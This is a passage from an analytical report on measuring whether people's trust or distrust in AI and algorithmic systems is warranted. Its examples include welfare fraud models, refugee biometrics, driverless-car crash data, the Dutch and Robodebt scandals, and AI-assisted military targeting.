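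People expected more errors from the second algorithm than from the second person. The difference was about as large among people who worked in technology, and scores on a 16-question test about AI did not affect it. Longoni and colleagues attribute the difference to a belief that algorithms are much alike. It almost disappeared when they told participants that different contractors build these systems and that the systems have little in common.

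The experiments leave some doubt about how much one algorithm's failure changed trust in others. Every participant read about a failure, so there is no record of what people would have expected without one, and some of the difference may have existed already. The effect of telling people that algorithms differ is good evidence that a general dislike of algorithms is not the whole explanation, but it does not show how much of the difference was there beforehand. It is also reasonable to take an algorithm's failure more seriously than a clerk's, because one algorithm may handle every claim in a state and a single clerk cannot. A further experiment partly answers this point, since a failure by an organisation's brand spread to other brands about as little as a person's failure spread to other people.

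Most of the ratings are of expected errors, which explain only part of the reluctance to apply. Longoni and colleagues estimate that higher expected error explained 24 to 30 percent of the difference in willingness to apply in the three experiments that measured it. In the police experiment, it explained about a quarter of the difference in trust. People seem to have had other reasons to avoid an agency that uses an algorithm. This fits the welfare surveys, where claimants were reluctant even when the AI made few extra mistakes.

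Only the police experiment measured trust in an institution. After reading about the failure of an algorithm that police in one county used to prevent child abuse, people reported much less trust in a Rhode Island police department that also used an algorithm. The question did not separate distrust of the department from distrust of its software.

The public rarely has the facts to judge whether spillover, where one system's failure makes people distrust another, is a mistake. A failure in one state is good evidence about another state's system if both bought the same program from the same supplier, but weak evidence if the systems share nothing, although both states may have rushed the purchase. An agency should tell people that its system is different only if it has checked that the difference matters to the failure.

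Human oversight also removed the effect. When participants learned that the second state's algorithm would only assist a person, who would make the final decision, they rated the likelihood of error at 4.30, well below the rating for an algorithm alone (5.39) and not significantly different from the rating for a person (4.60). They were assuming that the person would catch the algorithm's errors, but people can miss them, as did the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions.

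When an expert supported by AI makes a mistake, people may lose more trust in the expert than in the AI. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) reports an experiment in which, among the 219 participants whose expert had AI support, the expert's failure significantly lowered trust in the expert, but not in the AI or in the two as a team. The analysis did not test whether trust fell significantly more for the expert than for the AI, so it does not prove that people did not blame the AI.

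Together, the experiments suggest that trust in AI after a mistake depends partly on who is blamed for it. Suppose a caseworker stops a family's benefit because a model wrongly flagged them. People may expect other agencies' models to fail too if newspapers blame the model, but its reputation may survive if they blame the caseworker, even if it is wrong about every similar family. An agency that wants to keep its software therefore has a motive to call the mistake human error.

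### Refugee biometrics and acceptance without choice

People can sometimes avoid a benefits office they distrust, but refugees who depend on food aid usually cannot avoid the agency that distributes it. The United Nations refugee agency, UNHCR, registers refugees with fingerprints and iris scans, which software later matches to confirm their identity. In the Zaatari camp in Jordan, refugees have paid for food since 2016 by looking into a scanner at the supermarket till.

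Aid agencies have serious reasons for registering people biometrically. Many refugees arrive without papers, and registration gives them a record that can support a claim to protection or resettlement. Iris recognition doesn't depend on a ration card, which can be lost, sold or taken by force. Biometrics also make it hard for one person to register twice, which matters when donors give too little to feed everyone. In June 2019 the World Food Programme suspended part of its aid in Yemen, affecting about 850,000 people, in a dispute with the Houthi authorities over biometric registration. The agency wanted registration because food was being diverted from hungry people. It resumed deliveries two months later, after reaching an agreement with the authorities.

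Critics reply that consent means little when people who refuse may go hungry. They also worry about who will eventually hold the data, because a refugee cannot replace her fingerprints if they reach the government she fled. In 2021 Human Rights Watch reported that Bangladesh had given Myanmar data on Rohingya refugees that UNHCR had helped collect. It interviewed 24 refugees, and all but one said staff had told them only that they had to register to get aid. UNHCR disputed this, saying it had explained what the data was for and asked for consent to share it.

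Where food depends on registration, nearly everyone registers, so enrolment is very weak evidence of trust. Rohingya refugees went on strike in 2018 over new identity cards, partly because they feared what would happen to their data, yet most people in the camps eventually registered. A refugee may trust the scanner to recognise her, doubt that the agency will protect her data, and still enrol because her children need to eat. Enrolment would be better evidence of trust if she could get the same food, just as quickly, with an ordinary card.

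If someone she takes for an agency employee asks her directly, she may not want to criticise the agency that feeds her. Even a sincere answer might have little to do with how the agency behaves. Parviainen and colleagues describe a "dark side" of institutional trust, in which people who face procedures they cannot understand compensate for their lack of power with excessive, groundless trust in the authorities. On that account, people with little choice may report especially high trust.

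## How to measure affected people's trust and judge whether it is warranted

A national poll cannot show whether claimants trust a fraud model, because few respondents will have had contact with the model. If it has flagged one adult in 50, a poll of 1,000 adults will include about 20 flagged people, and a percentage based on 20 people can easily be wrong by 20 points. An office that wants to know how its software affects trust has to find the people the software affects and ask them about it.

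### Choosing the people and the questions

A fraud model affects the claimants it flags and anyone who depends on their payments. It also affects honest claimants it has not yet flagged, and people who gave up on a claim or never made one because they had heard about the model. The office can find current claimants in its records, but it has no file on people who never applied. Advice centres, food banks and community groups can help the office reach some of them, but not those who also avoid such places.

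Small groups need separate samples. The model in the earlier example flags 5 percent of honest claimants. Suppose 30 percent of those flagged trust the office to treat them fairly, compared with 70 percent of the honest claimants who are not flagged. If the office interviews 500 people from each group and pools the answers, it will report 50 percent. Weighting the groups by their real sizes gives 68 percent, which is correct for honest claimants as a whole but hides the low trust among those the model wrongly flagged. The office should therefore publish the result for each group.

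JD Power's *U.S. Robotaxi Experience Study* (2026) surveys people who have ridden in or observed driverless taxis in six cities. This sample is much closer to the affected population than a national one. Because only riders choose to use the taxis, their results should be reported separately from those of bystanders.

The question should name the system and the decision. An interviewer could explain that a computer program picks out benefit claims for staff to check, then ask how many of every 100 honest claimants it picks out in a year. The true answer in the example is five, so the office can see whether people overestimate or underestimate the errors. Before explaining the program, the interviewer should ask whether the claimant has heard of it, so that the office can count those who haven't as a separate group.

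The office can also check claimants' answers to some questions about the institution against its records. If claimants expect a wrongly stopped payment to take ten weeks to restore but the records show that it takes three, they trust the office too little on that point. If they expect a shorter wait than the records show, they trust the office too much.

Researchers can separate trust in the machine from trust in the institution by varying the two independently. Each participant reads that either the benefits office or an independent tribunal will decide a claim, with or without the program. Suppose average trust out of 100 is 45 when the office decides without the program and 40 when it decides with it, compared with 70 and 65 for the tribunal. The program then lowers trust by five points whichever body uses it, while having the office decide instead of the tribunal lowers trust by 25. Replacing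 the program would therefore do little to improve trust in the office.

Fixed questions can still miss what matters to people. In the *World Disasters Report 2026* (2026), published by the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation (IFRC), Ila Schoop Rutten compares poor consultation to asking people whether they received a red balloon and liked it, without finding out that they wanted a yellow one. The report concerns humanitarian aid, but the point also applies to a welfare survey, which could begin by asking claimants what they would need to know before relying on a decision.

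People who depend on an institution, such as refugees who must register their fingerprints to get food, may not feel free to criticise it. An outside organisation should therefore conduct the interviews, withhold respondents' names from the agency and explain that answers cannot affect a claim. It should also avoid publishing results for groups so small that agency staff could guess who answered. An interviewer who hears that a family has wrongly lost its income should be able to refer them for help.

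### Behaviour that may show distrust

Surveys miss people who will not talk to interviewers, so it helps to look at what affected people do, but every common sign of distrust has other possible causes.

| Behaviour | What else could explain it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible people do not claim | Shame, a difficult form, or not knowing about the benefit | Compare with an office that does not use the software |
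| More refused claimants appeal | A charity has started helping them, or refusals have become less accurate | Recheck a random sample of refusals |
| Fewer refused claimants appeal | Refusals have become more accurate, or people think appeals are hopeless | Recheck the sample and ask people why they did not appeal |
| People avoid the service | Cost, distance or a better alternative | See whether they return when a person handles the case |
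| People work around the system | A confusing form, a friend's advice or actual fraud | Watch volunteers complete the form and ask about each step |

To illustrate the first sign, suppose an office introduces a fraud model and the number of people who claim falls from 800 to 720 of every 1,000 who are eligible. In a similar office without the model, it falls from 800 to 770 over the same year. The model may then account for 50 of the 80 lost claimants. The comparison cannot prove that those 50 distrusted the software, since the first office may have introduced a longer form at the same time.

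Appeals are particularly easy to misread, because people may not appeal a decision even when they don't accept it. If 1,000 people receive wrong refusals and only 20 appeal, the other 980 may have missed the deadline or decided that an office which was wrong once would be wrong again. A fall in appeals is good news only if a fresh check of the files shows fewer wrong refusals.

### What the polls of 2026 measured

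In June 2026 Pew, an American polling organisation, asked 3,488 US adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel (Pew Research Center, 2026). They could choose "more excited than concerned", "more concerned than excited" or "equally concerned and excited". *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52 percent were more concerned than excited, up from 37 percent in 2021. Among adults under 30 the share rose from 31 to 55 percent.

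The question does not mention trust, and a person's concern may have nothing to do with errors. In the same survey, 71 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. Someone who fears for her job may become more concerned as AI becomes more reliable. Pew's figures are good evidence that Americans have grown uneasy about AI since 2021, mostly in the first two years. They cannot show that Americans trust any system too little.

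Polls that do ask about trust in AI in general cannot show whether people's answers are warranted. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 58 percent of Americans trusted AI not much or not at all, while about a third trusted it more than that. One respondent may have been thinking of a chatbot, another of faked videos and a third of the software that rejected her job application. These systems do different tasks and fail at different rates, so "AI" in general has no overall reliability to compare with the 58 percent. Averaging the systems' error rates would not solve this, because the result would depend on which systems the pollster included and how much weight each received.

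Asking about a particular use can give very different results. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that nearly everyone who uses chatbots for health finds the information helpful. But people who found it useless may have stopped using chatbots for this purpose, and advice that users find helpful can still be wrong. Doctors would have to check a sample of the answers to establish whether these users trust the chatbots too much.

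Other polls measure trust in institutions. Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) relies mainly on whether people trust AI brands "to do the right thing". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of the field, includes a poll by the polling company Ipsos, which asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025 whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. In Singapore 81 percent did, compared with 54 percent across all the countries and 31 percent in the United States.

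Singaporeans' and Americans' different levels of trust could both be warranted if Singapore's government regulates AI better. Judging that would require comparing what each government has done, which the Ipsos poll does not do. The wording of the question also matters. A Pew survey from the same spring, also covered in the AI Index, asked about regulating AI "effectively", and 44 percent of Americans trusted their government to do so, 13 points more than in the Ipsos poll. The two polls may also have differed in their samples and answer options.

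In Pew's 2025 survey, 47 percent of Americans distrusted the government on this. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports 67 percent from a Pew survey in February 2026. Readers should check that both surveys used the same question and answer options before treating the increase as a collapse in trust.

Ipsos also asked respondents whether they "trust artificial intelligence to not discriminate or show bias" toward any group, and whether they trust people not to. This wording is more useful because it specifies a kind of failure and allows a comparison with humans. If it also named a specific system, auditors could test whether that trust was warranted.

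### Driverless cars: comparing trust with the crash record

Driverless cars allow a much better comparison, because pollsters have asked about a particular risk and a company has published its crash rates. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) surveyed 1,112 Americans in May and asked which car is currently safer to encounter when crossing at a crosswalk. Sixty-one percent chose a car driven by an average person, and 11 percent chose a driverless car. The rest saw no difference or were not sure.

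Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compares its cars with the average human driver over the same distance in the same areas. Its figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

| Crashes that injured someone | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per million miles, five areas together | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| Per million miles, San Francisco | 6.71 | 0.67 | 90% |
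| Per million miles, Los Angeles | 2.49 | 0.86 | 65% |
| Involving pedestrians, whole distance | 93 expected | 7 | 93% |

The last row covers almost the same question as the poll. With only seven crashes, the true rate could be about twice as high, but that would still be roughly 85 percent below the human rate. If people had Waymo in mind, most were wrong about which car is safer at a crosswalk. But YouGov asked about driverless cars in general, and Waymo's record isn't evidence about other companies' cars.

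Because Waymo produced these figures and benefits from them, the method needs checking. The crash counts come from federally required reports, and Waymo lets anyone download the data. Independent reviewers have examined the method for scientific journals. The human rate depends more on judgment, because many people never report a crash to the police. Waymo assumes that 32 percent of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate accordingly. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74 percent. The difference would disappear only if Waymo had overstated the human rate more than fivefold.

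*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* presents the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles, which found 64 crashes serious enough that a driver would have had to report them to the police. The institute is a research body funded by insurers, who pay for crashes, so its conclusion that Waymo's cars crash less often is useful support. The analysis is not fully independent, because the institute relied on Waymo for the mileage and Waymo lists it among its research partners.

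The figures also leave out a lot. Waymo does not report deaths separately because its cars have not driven far enough for a reliable comparison. It combines results from years of software versions, so a recent update could be worse than average and barely change the total. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a careful driver may be considerably safer than it. Injury counts also do not cover every failure. The San Francisco Chronicle (2026) describes a power cut in which hundreds of Waymo cars stopped in intersections because they could not cope without traffic lights. A resident stuck behind them had reason to trust the service less, even if nobody was hurt.

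For some people, the most important omission is freeways. Waymo had too few freeway miles to make a comparison, so the 82 percent applies only to surface streets. On November 11, 2026, California's motor vehicle department barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and that a separate incident involved highway patrol vehicles. Similar incidents in May had led to a restriction and corrective steps, but the problem returned. The department called it an imminent hazard to public safety.

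Waymo then also paused freeway rides elsewhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). A road worker on Route 101 had good reason to distrust these cars in October, but a pedestrian in San Francisco who thought them more dangerous than human drivers was probably wrong, so a single national trust score cannot be right for both.

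Most people in the national polls have not ridden in a driverless car and do not report living where driverless taxis operate. Only 19 percent of YouGov's respondents, about 210 people, said that driverless taxis operated where they lived. *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) found that 40 percent of people who had ridden in one would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5 percent of those who had not. Riding may build trust, but people who already felt comfortable were also more likely to ride.

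Surveys of residents avoid part of this problem, because residents share the streets with the cars whether or not they ride in them. Their results differ between cities. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) describes a survey of 1,280 people in Los Angeles County, most of whom doubted that the cars were safe. In San Francisco, GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) found that support for allowing driverless passenger service rose from 44 percent in September 2023 to 67 percent in July 2025. GrowSF is a local political group, and people may support a service because it is convenient rather than because they trust it.

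Waymo's cars have similar crash rates in San Francisco and Los Angeles, but their reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers is larger in San Francisco, mainly because human drivers there crash more. Residents also seem more favourable in San Francisco, but this is weak evidence that their trust follows this difference. A better survey would ask residents of each city how many injury crashes Waymo has for every 100 that average drivers would have over the same distance. On Waymo's figures, the answer is about 10 in San Francisco and 35 in Los Angeles. If residents' guesses were similar in both cities, their trust would not be following this difference.

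### When distrust was warranted: the Dutch and Australian scandals

A low trust score does not always need correcting. Dutch parents were right to distrust the childcare benefits system, for reasons that went well beyond the algorithm described at the start. That algorithm used machine learning on past cases to decide which applications to treat as risky, but some of the best-known investigations began when staff suspected a childcare agency and then pursued the parents who used it. The tax authorities often demanded a whole year's allowance back over a small mistake, such as a missing document or an unpaid contribution.

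People made those choices, and the courts upheld the harsh repayment rule for years. In its 2020 report *Unprecedented Injustice*, a Dutch parliamentary inquiry criticised ministers, parliament, the courts and the tax authorities. A perfectly fair scoring model would have spared some families an investigation, but would not have made the repayment rule fair or given parents an explanation, so their distrust was warranted mainly as distrust of the institution.

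From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income that benefit claimants had declared every two weeks with their annual pay in tax records. When the two did not match and the claimant did not supply other evidence, the scheme divided the annual pay evenly across the year, which gives wrong two-week figures for people whose income varies. The scheme used no AI in the sense of software that learns from data.

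Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. She correctly declares no income while she is claiming. The calculation spreads her annual pay of A$26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, so it shows A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight she claimed, and the government sends her a debt notice. The same calculation gives the right answer for someone whose pay never changes.

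Under the scheme, the government claimed debts of about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, according to the federal judge who approved a settlement in 2021. The government had conceded in 2019 that it could not lawfully base debts on averaged income alone. In 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, called the scheme "crude and cruel".

Claimants in Australia could find the error more easily than the Dutch parents could, because a set of payslips was enough to reveal it. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal found that averaging did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal those rulings, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so most other claimants never heard of them. The scheme continued for more than two years after the first ruling. A claimant who won her appeal could reasonably trust the tribunal more and the department less.

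Behaviour would have been a misleading guide to trust in that period, because people also paid for reasons other than trust. The government collected roughly A$750 million from people it had wrongly billed. Some may have believed the notice, while others no longer had the payslips from years earlier that they needed to dispute it, or feared what would happen if they refused to pay.

Under Jacovi and colleagues' causal test, a parent's distrust of the Dutch office was warranted if it grew with each unanswered letter. Someone who distrusted the office only because she disliked computers was right by luck. People do not need to identify the faulty part for their distrust to be warranted. Few Australians could have explained the legal problem with averaging, but a bill based on income they had never earned was good evidence that something was wrong.

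Both scandals also show that the amount of AI in a system is a poor guide to how much distrust it deserves. Robodebt's calculations required only division, so an office that reviews its machine-learning models but not its spreadsheets could repeat the same failure.

### Civilians exposed to AI-assisted targeting

No published survey appears to have measured trust in AI-assisted targeting among civilians near military targets, who have the most to lose from an error and the least information about it. The participants in the experiments described earlier were soldiers, officers and members of the public, so we can't learn from those results how a family in Gaza sees software that may help select the house next door as a target.

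Such a survey would be difficult as well as dangerous for interviewers. People flee, lose their phones and move again, so no list of residents stays accurate, and the survey cannot include people who have been killed. Respondents may suspect that an interviewer works for one of the armies, and a record of who said what could put respondents at risk. If an interviewer cannot keep those records safe, it is better not to do the survey.

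It would be hard to isolate trust in the software even with a safe and representative survey. A family whose home is hit usually has no way to know whether a program proposed it as a target, an analyst found it or the strike was aimed at something else and missed. Their answers about AI would mostly reflect news reports and their view of the army. Interviewers could learn more by asking about what people have seen, such as whether warnings arrived in time, whether the places named as safe were safe and whether anyone investigated a mistake. They would learn little from whether people fled, because people flee from bombs however an army chooses its targets.

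In the Lieber Institute's *Algorithms of War* (2024), Omar Yousef Shehabi and Asaf Lubin acknowledge that very little about Israel's military AI programs is public. One program, the Gospel, recommends targets that commanders can check with human analysts. Shehabi and Lubin argue that the scale of death and destruction in Gaza creates a strong initial case that the army has not set up its AI tools to minimise harm to civilians. That scale is a serious reason to distrust the campaign, but it cannot show how much of the harm came from the software, since the army's rules on acceptable civilian deaths and Hamas's use of civilian areas also affect the toll.

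An accuracy figure would not be enough to judge whether trust is warranted either. In a hypothetical campaign, an army strikes 100 people its software has proposed. Ninety are combatants, ten are civilians wrongly identified as combatants, and each strike also kills two civilian bystanders. The strikes kill 210 civilians, only ten of them because of wrong identification. Better software that halved those errors would reduce the total to 205. A rule that allowed fewer bystander deaths would help civilians far more, although it would not make the software look more accurate.

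To judge whether their distrust is warranted, civilians would need figures for the whole process, including how many proposed targets the army struck, how many turned out to be wrong, how many bystanders it was prepared to kill and how long people spent reviewing each proposal. Comparing these figures with those for strikes planned without the software would show whether the software had made things better or worse. Shehabi and Lubin quote the legal scholar Ashley Deeks, who wants militaries to explain why they use predictive algorithms, how they will keep that use lawful and how they will limit its drawbacks. Such explanations would help, but they describe intentions, and civilians also need to know the results.

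Armies have good reason for secrecy, because an enemy who learns how the software picks targets can hide from it or feed it false signs. Publishing totals months later would reveal much less than publishing the selection rules. An outside body could also examine individual strikes in confidence and publish its findings. Civilians would then have to decide whether to trust that body, which would be hard if one of the warring governments had appointed it.

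### Raising trust or making it easier to judge

Institutions that find low trust often respond by communicating better, and there are good arguments for doing so. Distrust can keep people from getting help they need. Humanitarian workers and technologists at a workshop described by IFRC warned that silence leaves room for false information, and they recommended working through sources that communities already trust. The driverless-car figures also support better communication, because if most people are wrong about which car is safer at a crosswalk, someone should tell them.

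In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that the aim should be for people to place trust well, by trusting the trustworthy and refusing to trust the rest, rather than to raise trust in general. She also doubted polls that reported a crisis of trust, because people who say they distrust doctors or the police still turn to them for help. That argument is weaker for claimants, who often have nowhere else to turn. But her main point applies more strongly to claimants, because a campaign that had persuaded Australians to trust Robodebt would have led more of them to pay debts they did not owe.

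O'Neill thought publishing more information was not enough, because a large volume of documents can leave people no better able to judge and can hide a deception as easily as reveal it. In later work she argued that people need evidence they can use to judge whether someone is honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand. A benefits office could provide some of this evidence by sending a letter that shows its calculation on one page. If letters had said "We divided your annual pay by 26", many Australians could have found the mistake in minutes.

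One objection to relying on such checks is that they give more work to the people with the least time and money. The Australians who found the mistake still had to prove it, sometimes with payslips several years old. A means of checking is therefore of little use unless the office has to respond and stops collecting the money while it does. Most people will also need someone to check on their behalf, such as an auditor, a court or a welfare adviser. California's order shows how valuable such a body can be, although the department issued it on November 11 and the public did not learn of it until November 17.

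The two approaches conflict less once a system has earned trust, because people cannot take account of a good record they have never heard of. Telling honest communication from persuasion is difficult, but an experiment could help. Researchers could prepare the same kind of leaflet for two fraud models, one that rarely flags honest people and one that often does, giving each model's true results. If claimants who read the leaflets come to trust the first model more and the second less, the leaflets are helping them judge. If their trust in both models rises, the office should not send the leaflets out.
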